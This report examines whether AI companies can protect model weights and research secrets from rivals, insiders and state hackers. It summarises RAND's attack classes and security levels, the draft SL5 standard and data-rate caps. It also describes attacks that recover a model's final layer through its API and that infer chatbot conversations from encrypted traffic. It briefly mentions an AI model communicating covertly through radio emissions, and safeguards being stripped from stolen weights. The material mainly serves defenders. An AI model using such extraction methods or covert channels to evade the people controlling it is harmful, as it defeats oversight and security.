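# Can competing AI companies keep their research secret from rivals and state hackers?

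## What AI companies keep secret, and from whom

A few companies build frontier models, AI systems that match or exceed the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, and DeepSeek is among the best known in China. The American companies mostly sell access to their strongest models over the internet. They keep secret the files that make up these models, the methods used to build them and their plans for the next ones. Rival firms, criminals and foreign intelligence services all want this information.

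Whether an AI company can keep a secret depends on what the secret is, who wants it and how long it has to be kept. A firm may have no trouble hiding a product plan from a competitor for a month, but little hope of hiding a simple research idea from a determined foreign government for five years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines what precautions a company would probably need to protect a given piece of knowledge against an adversary of a given strength. Most technical secrets in AI lose their value as the field moves on, so few need protecting indefinitely. The answer also depends on how much disruption the company will accept, because precautions that stop spies tend to get in the way of researchers too.

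### Weights

A trained language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the weights because they embody all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. A thief avoids nearly all of this cost but, according to RAND, still needs computing power to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from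 the weights themselves.

RAND nonetheless expected weights to be easier to protect than architecture. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so defenders have a better chance of noticing or blocking an unauthorised copy. A company uses its weights constantly, but few of those uses require anyone to read the whole file, and engineers can work through an interface that lets them run the model without copying it. An architecture is far smaller, so someone can send it over a network or memorise it. Many more people also need to know it, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers trying to make the model run faster.

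This comparison does not mean that weights are safe. Their large file size protects them less than it seems to, since *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking weights more than sixteenfold with little loss, provided the thief does not need the compressed version to run efficiently. A company also cannot keep the file offline, because paying customers expect to use the model. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control. Serving customers spreads the model over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, where the same file stays unchanged through millions of requests.

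### Algorithmic secrets

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished idea or method that makes training or running a model cheaper or better. It might be a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, a technique for refining a model after its main training, or a way to run it on fewer chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. Over the same period, companies increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increased effective computing power roughly fifteenfold a year. At the estimated rate of improvement in methods, a rival who is a year behind but otherwise equal needs about three times the hardware to get the same result. The estimate covers both published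 and unpublished ideas, though, so it can't be used to value any one company's secrets.

The study distinguishes several properties that affect how hard such a secret is to keep. One is size. A tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others are how many colleagues need the idea to do their jobs and whether it is in a document, a code repository or somebody's head. Outsiders can detect some ideas from the model's behaviour or speed, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. Two further properties affect how much a thief would want the idea: whether it works on other models and hardware, and how long it gives an advantage. That can be weeks or years, depending on how soon a better method replaces it or somebody else thinks of it.

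Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. It is so compact that, had it been secret, someone could have learned it from an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give a thief one working system immediately, while a stolen research idea can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the core of this method before its publication would not have gained a chatbot, but they could have made each of their later models much more usable. To do so, they would have needed their own chips, data and skilled engineers.

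Guarding ideas makes ordinary work harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of training data. If the company has no internal barriers, she asks on the messaging service Slack, and a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read. An intruder who takes over any one of their accounts gets it too. Under the strictest arrangement in the study, Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, two researchers prepare a summary that leaves the recipe out, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a storage device because no network connects the two teams. An intruder who controlled every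 computer in her department would learn nothing about the recipe. But research at that company would presumably be slow, especially for those who most need to combine ideas from several teams.

The 20 experts consulted for the study argued more about this trade-off than about the facts behind it. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong measures had significant drawbacks.

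### Code, data, unreleased models and plans

Training code is harder to steal than ideas but easier to steal than weights. It is too long to memorise in full, but it is much smaller than a weight file, and the people who write it have copies on their machines. A thief who gets it saves months of engineering and can learn many of the algorithmic secrets it contains.

RAND noted that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can frequently assemble something similar. But a rival cannot buy a company's method of selecting and cleaning the data, or the data that the company produces for itself. Evaluation sets, the questions a company uses to test its models, are tiny by comparison. If the questions leak into training data, a model can learn the answers, and its score no longer measures ability.

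Business plans cover release dates, prices, chip purchases and research priorities. They are short, executives and partners have to share them, and most stop being secret on the day they are announced. Research priorities can stay useful to rivals for longer, because a company that knows which approach a leading competitor has abandoned can avoid the cost of trying it.

Unreleased models are also weights, but they deserve separate treatment. Delaney and Acharya describe how staff test and refine a model for months before the public sees it. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition, and the company did not plan to release it for months. Companies delay release partly for safety and partly for competitive reasons, since selling a model that speeds up research would give rivals the same help. Delaney and Acharya argue that a foreign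 state trying to reach the front of the field would want to steal a model while it is still internal, because stealing it after release would be too late.

That makes unreleased models more attractive to steal, but not necessarily easier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and possibly harder. This fits the contrast in *CloakLM*, since a model that serves no outside customers doesn't have to be stored in as many places.

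### The attackers

RAND sorts attack operations into five classes, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state effort with a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion. Attackers also differ in their ability to use what they steal.

A rival firm already has chips, data and engineers, so it can use a stolen idea at once. In principle, it could also sell access to stolen weights at almost no cost of its own. But if an established company did this, the weights in its product would be evidence against it, and the victim could sue under trade secret law. A stolen idea is much harder to trace once the company has used it in its next model.

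Few criminal gangs could train a frontier model from a stolen recipe, but they can sell the recipe to someone who could, or demand money for not publishing it. They can also use a stolen model for fraud or hacking, if they can pay for the computing to run it.

An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who takes or leaks information. Insiders may want money, revenge or a better job elsewhere, and some work for one of the other attackers. They are already inside most of the defences. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials described this as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. A charge does not establish guilt, but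 the alleged method would evade software that only watches for large file transfers.

Intelligence services are the most patient attackers and have the widest choice of methods: they can intercept communications, recruit staff or place their own candidates in a company's hiring process. Theft gives their governments military and economic capability, and a country under American export controls on advanced chips can steal a finished model instead of acquiring the hardware to train one. To counter this threat, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence agencies, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

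### How a rival comes to know

Knowledge reaches a rival in four ways: break-ins, people, the model's own answers, and lawful means. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned against treating any one of these as the full explanation for how Chinese companies keep pace.

In a break-in, an attacker gets into a computer system and copies data out, which security specialists call exfiltration. The attacker may get in through a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Another route is a supply-chain attack, in which the intruder compromises software, equipment or a supplier that the target trusts. Often the way in is simpler, such as an exposed password or a badly configured system, which the experts in the Brass-Gershovich study rated as usable even by amateurs.

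People carry secrets out in their heads and on their devices, and reveal them in conversation, sometimes without meaning to. The same experts consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern about algorithmic secrets. Human intelligence here means bribery, extortion, planting employees and carefully drawing information out of people in conversation. The ranking reflects professional judgement at a workshop in May 2025, not a count of thefts.

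A model's answers reveal information about it. A rival can collect them and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation, without access to the original model's weights. Even ordinary users can learn what is possible by using a product. When companies released reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, every competitor could see the general idea, even if details of how to train one remained secret.

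Rivals can lawfully learn ideas from published papers and from open-weight models, which anyone may download, or rediscover them independently. A scientist who changes employer may also bring general skill and experience, though not the former employer's documents. Security measures can't prevent any of this, so the pace of other people's research limits how long a company can keep even a perfectly guarded idea to itself. A rival's success is therefore weak evidence of theft. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this at least partly to algorithmic innovation. (The company's $5.6 million cost figure covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research.) Toner told senators that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake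 to base policy on the assumption that they rely on theft alone. Toner also considers American companies vulnerable to intrusion and insiders.

### Why it matters beyond profit

A company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers, but not when a copy of its model runs on somebody else's machines. Training a model to refuse requests does build some safeguards into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that anyone who has the weights could remove those safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

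Secrecy has its own dangers, which complicates the case for more of it. Delaney and Acharya want stronger protection for internal models, but they also complain that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see what those models do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it unresolved whether society gains or loses from the spread of ideas that make AI better in general.

Secrecy also serves the public by letting a developer who is ahead stop to test and repair a model without falling behind, a freedom it loses if its work leaks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe, with what he called "real commercial consequences". In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that the whole field should slow down so that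 work on preventing harm can catch up. Two months later, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). In the announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

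In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In Lifland's view, it would therefore probably require an agreement between the two countries.

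## Expert analyses of how well model weights can be protected

Much of the vocabulary of AI security comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. At the time, AI companies had begun to promise stronger security for more dangerous models but had not specified what that security would involve. The RAND researchers, led by Sella Nevo, wanted to give companies and governments a common way to describe which attackers a given set of precautions would stop.

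The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The researchers used these interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights. A real operation would usually combine several.

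The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over people's accounts, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, interception and other unusual routes into data or networks, physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence. The techniques range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND normally included a technique only if there was evidence that somebody had used it in the real world. It made exceptions for some techniques that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and for a few state techniques that lacked public evidence but that several experts vouched for.

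The experts then helped score how feasible each attack vector was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them provisional scores, collected their objections and held workshops to debate them. The final scores are rough averages that required some interpretation, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, because RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

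Each score estimates whether a single operation could carry out the technique against an average technology company with only basic security. If the technique exists to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the estimate is for a company that has that defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other barriers remain. The score also describes the most capable attacker in the class, not a typical one. A 5 for bribery, for example, would mean that the most capable spy agency could probably use bribery to get closer to the weights at an ordinary company, not that it could probably obtain OpenAI's weights that way.

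### Classes of attack and levels of protection

RAND calls its five classes of attack operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines them by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
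| OC2 | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack tools |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access |
| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
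| OC5 | The few operations that leading states care about most | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND put insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because protecting against either takes a similar level of investment, even though a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate.

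According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. With that many attempts, an attacker can have a low chance of success on each one and still be likely to succeed at least once. Suppose that each attempt on a company has a 5% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% after 20 attempts and more than 99% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, though. A company that catches one intruder may close the same route to the next, and attempts that rely on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. States also have many targets besides AI companies.

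RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection needed against the attack class with the same number. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

SL1 is basic good practice, such as multifactor authentication, access logs and commercial security products. RAND considers it reliable only against the most trivial attackers. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, encrypts them when they move and monitors copies across its network. It also brings in outside reviewers to look for gaps. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, so they remain one of the biggest risks.

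SL3 deals with them mainly by reducing access. Fewer people may work with the weights, and they must use a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that a thief who gets through one still faces the other.

At SL4, the company does not rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Dedicated hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, so an intruder who takes over the software cannot simply remove the limit. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data even during processing, protects the weights while the model runs, although researchers have found ways to attack it. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and looks for zero-days itself. Because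 state attackers may hold many zero-days, RAND asks for four independent layers of security.

SL5 adds isolation by keeping the weights, except for copies in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Everyone who enters is supervised, and even people with permission cannot take out large amounts of data. The company adds noise and delays to frustrate side-channel attacks, which infer information from by-products of computing such as timing or power use. It makes critical hardware and software itself or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. Even if an important system breaks down, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the fault. SL5 has eight independent layers of security.

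Eight layers of security can protect much better than two or four if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer. Two independent layers would let the attacker through 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight only 0.4%. If there is also a 10% chance that the attacker finds one flaw, or recruits one insider, that opens all eight, the overall risk rises to just over 10%. If an administrator who can open only five of the layers cooperates, the attacker must still get through the other three and has a 12.5% chance of doing so. Whether the layers share staff, suppliers or software therefore matters more than how many there are.

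RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies that wanted to serve customers at SL5 would need new equipment, such as a specialised device that runs a model without releasing its weights, and probably help from national security agencies. RAND deliberately left out measures that required novel research or might prove infeasible. It thought reaching SL5 would take years of development and construction, but no new scientific discovery.

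### Where RAND's experts disagreed

The experts agreed less about how to stop stronger attackers. They largely accepted the lists of measures for SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some believed SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo argued for small numbers using the example of a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees. If all 50 can read the weights, there is almost a two-thirds chance that at least one leaks them.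 With 20 employees, the chance would be about one third. The 98% is hypothetical, and Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people. The example explains why RAND puts so much emphasis on interfaces, since an employee who can run a model without reading its weights adds little to this risk.

RAND says the experts also had a heated debate about limiting the output of systems that hold weights. Supporters thought limits could be extremely useful without disrupting legitimate work, while opponents thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. RAND kept the limits in its benchmark, and they have since become central to plans for SL5.

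### The draft SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to turn the top security level, SL5, into practical plans. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published version 0.1 in March 2026 after developing it with engineers from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force does not expect companies to work under these conditions today. It wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

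The draft assumes an OC5 attacker. Its main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. The protected network serves no outside customers, which removes much of the difficulty that RAND saw in 2024. It also means that a company could follow the draft fully and still have no SL5 protection for the models it sells.

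The design puts several isolated networks inside a larger isolated network. An air gap separates the outer network from all outside networks, including the internet. Staff can develop ideas in the outer network, and AI models can run experiments there in confined environments. It also contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to their weights, for example to train or run them. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Every program must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there. Each enclave must stay within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

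The outer network can extend to other sites over encrypted lines, as long as each line has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product isn't enough to expose the traffic. The protected areas have interlocking entrance doors, no wireless equipment and generally no windows. Shielded racks block radio emissions that might reveal what the machines are doing or that an AI model might use to communicate secretly.

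Staff vetting has five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, at least two of them must be present at all times, and the company rescreens them every 13 months. At lower tiers, the company may restrict second jobs or ask staff to report foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearance, but they don't know whether it is strong enough for the attacker they have in mind. Closing the gap may take classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

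That is the first of the draft's major open questions. Another is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data and other inputs, which could sabotage a model or turn it against its owner. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen incoming data but acknowledges that existing methods fail against sophisticated attackers. It is also unclear whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Smaller uncertainties include whether suitable chips will arrive in time and how reassuring a facility's certification can be if it comes from the company's own security chief.

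The timetable may be too slow. To explain why the work is urgent, Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei suggested that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, the models that most need SL5 protection could exist before the facilities are built.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

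The strongest protection in the draft is a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave an enclave, which is meant to work even if nobody detects the theft. The draft gives no figure for the cap but calls for each company to set one, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. An appendix lists the specific threshold as an open question.

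Under a hypothetical cap of 10 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte weight file (16 trillion bits) would take about 18.5 days to transfer if the thief could use the whole connection without interruption. Doing so would leave no capacity for legitimate work and would be hard to miss. A 50-kilobyte description of a training method would take 0.04 seconds to transfer.

Eighteen days might be enough time to catch an intruder, but not one who stayed hidden for months. To make stealing the same file take two years, the company would have to lower the cap to about a quarter of a megabit per second. Compressing the weights sixteenfold, as in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, would cut the original 18.5 days to about 28 hours. If a thief could do this inside the enclave, the cap would have to be around 16 kilobits per second for the theft to take two years.

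A cap that tight would interfere with research. At roughly four characters per token, 16 kilobits per second carries about 500 tokens of uncompressed text per second. That is enough for ten AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each, but a company automating its research might want many thousands of agents. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save capacity. The company could discard a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, combine results into summaries, or send out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. It could also move systems that need large amounts of data into the enclave. The approach depends on the model being much larger than the output the company needs from it, and they say that companies need other controls where that isn't true.

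Training across several sites would suffer most. Copies of a model at different sites have to exchange large updates, which would exceed the cap, so staff would have to carry encrypted storage devices between enclaves. The draft suggests synchronising the copies this way once a day but says that training across sites may be infeasible.

The 0.04-second figure suggests that no usable cap would protect algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security levels to cover these secrets by relying on separating teams, as in the example of Dr Chen and the training recipe. At the highest level, the measures include a ban on remote work on protected ideas, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A company can also aim for different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for weights and SL2 for research ideas.

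### Can a company keep a model from a leading state?

The best-known warning is *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the leading American AI companies treated security as an afterthought and were on course to hand their most important work to China. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that, even if companies made an all-out effort to protect the weights of a human-level AI system, China would probably still be able to steal them if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that getting the risk below 10% would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner reasoned that only governments can investigate employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on long experience of state espionage, though he acknowledged that their own security record was far from perfect.

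Aschenbrenner saw some hope because he believed that China had not yet grasped the importance of advanced AI, and that companies therefore only had to keep ahead of its ordinary industrial espionage for the time being. To those who feared that security would slow American research, he replied that a 10% slowdown might hurt one company in competition with others, but the country would be better off keeping a lead that grew at 90% of the usual speed than having rivals steal all of it. The assumption that rivals would steal the whole lead is doubtful, since a vulnerable company does not necessarily lose everything and not every thief can use what it takes.

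He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but the absence of a confirmed case would not prove him wrong, because a theft by an intelligence service might leave no public trace.

The RAND experts who thought nothing could stop an OC5 operation were more pessimistic still. They have a good case. An attacker needs only one open route, so defenders have to keep every route closed for years. A model in use has to be connected to people, software and other machines, all of which the attacker can target. Companies in a race will find it hardest to accept the measures most likely to help, especially complete isolation and a trustworthy source for every component. They may adopt weaker substitutes and persuade themselves that these are equivalent. If so, governments would do better to prepare for what happens after a theft.

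Part of this dispute is about what "state-proof" means, since no serious advocate of SL5 promises perfect security. A reasonable target might be an 80 to 90% chance that one of China's highest-priority operations would fail to steal the weights within two years. Pessimists consider even that unrealistic for a file in constant use. Meeting the target would still leave a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two years, or roughly 23 to 43% over five years if the risk continued at the same rate.

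Whether that is acceptable depends on why the theft matters. A company worried about its commercial lead may need to protect a model only until a better one replaces it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that he mainly worried about somebody using a stolen model to do something terrible, and a newer model would not make the stolen one less dangerous.

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more hopeful in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He accepts that companies cannot afford to protect everything against sophisticated states, but thinks they can protect the weights of their most important models. Like RAND, he reasons that the files are large and the need for direct access to them is limited, and he wants engineers to build speed limits into the connections. He aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it.

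That is easier than preventing theft altogether, but it may still be hard against a state that cannot get enough chips, which might be willing to pay more for a stolen model than the model originally cost to train. An OC5 budget of up to $1 billion is close to one published estimate of the cost of a frontier training run.

Brundage argues that strong security is possible, citing nuclear weapons, which states have protected while keeping them ready for use, and the private keys that underpin secure internet traffic. Both comparisons are imperfect. Unlike a warhead, weights can be stolen without going missing, because a thief can copy them. A private key is tiny and can stay inside a small device that performs a few simple operations, whereas a frontier model has to run across many chips. Still, private keys show that people can use a secret constantly without ever seeing it, and Brundage wants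 something similar for weights. He calls for public investment in confidential computing and in secure interfaces that companies could share, so that no company has to bear the whole cost.

Brundage and Aschenbrenner disagree more sharply about algorithmic secrets. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, but is somewhat reassured that rivals would need computing hardware to use them. Aschenbrenner considered these secrets the more urgent problem because companies were already developing the methods behind future systems. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the important details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely. He also observed that some trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could reveal the secrets behind it in an hour's conversation.

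None of these experts expects companies to protect their weights alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Governments could also try to deter theft. *AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Deterrence can work without a perfect defence, but only if the victim discovers the theft and identifies the thief.

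### How far to trust the experts

Expert judgement is most reliable where experts have seen many attacks. Criminals try stolen passwords and exploit unpatched software every day, so specialists can learn which precautions work, and their broad agreement on SL1 and SL2 deserves considerable trust. They have much less evidence to learn from at the highest security levels. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The people with the best evidence therefore cannot publish it, and everyone else has to extrapolate from public cases. RAND warned that relying only on detected operations would underestimate the threat.

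Experts' recommendations also depend on where they have worked. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some specialists from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the intelligence veterans know something the others do not or are recommending what their old employers always did.

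Another limitation is that the scores in that study reflect how many experts considered an attack feasible, not how often it would work. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, and the researchers converted the combined answers into a five-point scale.

The main documents are also not fully independent of one another. Vijay Bolina, a former security chief at Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, who held the same post at Google Cloud, contributed to RAND's 2024 report, the draft SL5 Standard and *AI Security Priorities*. Nevo is a senior author of two of the three. Agreement among these documents therefore partly reflects the views of the same people. Some of those people also stand to gain from stronger security requirements. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and the paper discloses that several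 of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. This conflict of interest does not make the advice wrong, and it would be hard to find many people who understand the field but have no stake in it.

Even so, the lists of attacks and precautions help expose weak claims. A company that keeps copies of its weights on laptops does not meet SL2, and one that limits data transfers only in software does not meet SL4. Proving that a company is secure is much harder. Even if experts agree, they cannot measure how often an OC5 operation would succeed against a finished SL5 facility, because there is none to test. RAND judged in 2024 that such a facility was not yet possible, and the task force does not expect one before 2028.

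## Technical tests of leaks, hardware protection and AI-run attacks

Researchers have tested individual ways a secret can get out, measuring how much of a model leaks through its answers, what eavesdroppers learn from encrypted traffic, and how far an AI system gets when told to break into a network. These measurements are more reliable than expert scores, but each applies only to the equipment and conditions tested.

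### Recovering part of a model through its public interface

In early 2024, OpenAI and Google sold access to models whose size and structure they kept secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a paying customer could work out some of these details. They recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

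A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The length of that list, called the model's width or hidden dimension, roughly indicates the model's size. The final layer turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which determines how likely that token is to come next. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

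An observer can work out the width from the output because the model computes its long list of scores from a shorter list of hidden numbers. In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five, each of the five scores is a fixed mixture of the same two hidden numbers. After seeing the scores for two different prompts, an observer can write the scores for any third prompt as a combination of the first two, and can conclude that the width is two. With a width of 2,048, the observer needs 2,048 sets of scores before every further set can be written as a combination of the earlier ones.

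The scores for a prompt *p* are **W***g*(*p*), where *g*(*p*) is the hidden list of *h* numbers and **W** is the final layer. The scores for many prompts, placed side by side, form a matrix **Q** = **WH**, whose rank (the number of independent columns) cannot exceed *h*. With more than *h* varied prompts, the rank almost always equals *h*. Because computers round their numbers, real scores never fit this pattern exactly, so the researchers looked for the point where new independent information drops to the level of rounding error.

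They first tried this on six open-weight models, and for five of them the estimated width was within one of the published width. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, then showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The same calculation also recovers the final layer, except for a mixing of its columns that cannot be determined from the scores.

Commercial interfaces did not show customers all the scores, but they offered two optional settings. One displayed probabilities for the most likely tokens, and the other made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by using the two together.

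| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that the widths were right. The researchers did not extract the GPT-3.5 layers and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the models' widths. But Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

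OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Banning customers from using the two settings together makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A company can also remove a setting, limit its use or add noise to the scores, but all these measures make the product somewhat less useful. Carlini and colleagues doubted that companies could hide the scores completely in the long run, because customers want them and attackers can infer them in other ways.

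The final layer is a small part of a model, holding about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4%, in the largest LLaMA model the researchers tested. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. Other researchers have instead copied a model's behaviour, which is a form of distillation. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes doing this to commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines.

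### Eavesdropping on chatbots and shared chips

Encryption hides what a message says, but usually not how long it is or when it was sent. Chatbots tend to send each answer in pieces as they write it, so an eavesdropper sees a sequence of packet sizes that follows the lengths of the words. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to recover the text from these sequences. The models accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

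Grouping several tokens into each packet makes a conversation harder to reconstruct, but the pattern of packet sizes and delays can still reveal its topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested this on 28 models. They trained software to distinguish conversations about one sensitive subject, such as money laundering, from ordinary traffic. In a simulated search for one such conversation among 10,000 others, the software caught 5 to 20% of its targets on many of the models without raising any false alarms. Padding the packets, grouping tokens and adding dummy packets each helped, but none gave complete protection.

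The eavesdropper must be able to watch the connection, as an internet provider or intelligence service can, and must choose the subject in advance. Neither attack exposes the model's weights. But when an AI company's staff discuss unpublished work with a model over the internet, an eavesdropper might learn who is working on what, which would help a spy agency decide whom to approach.

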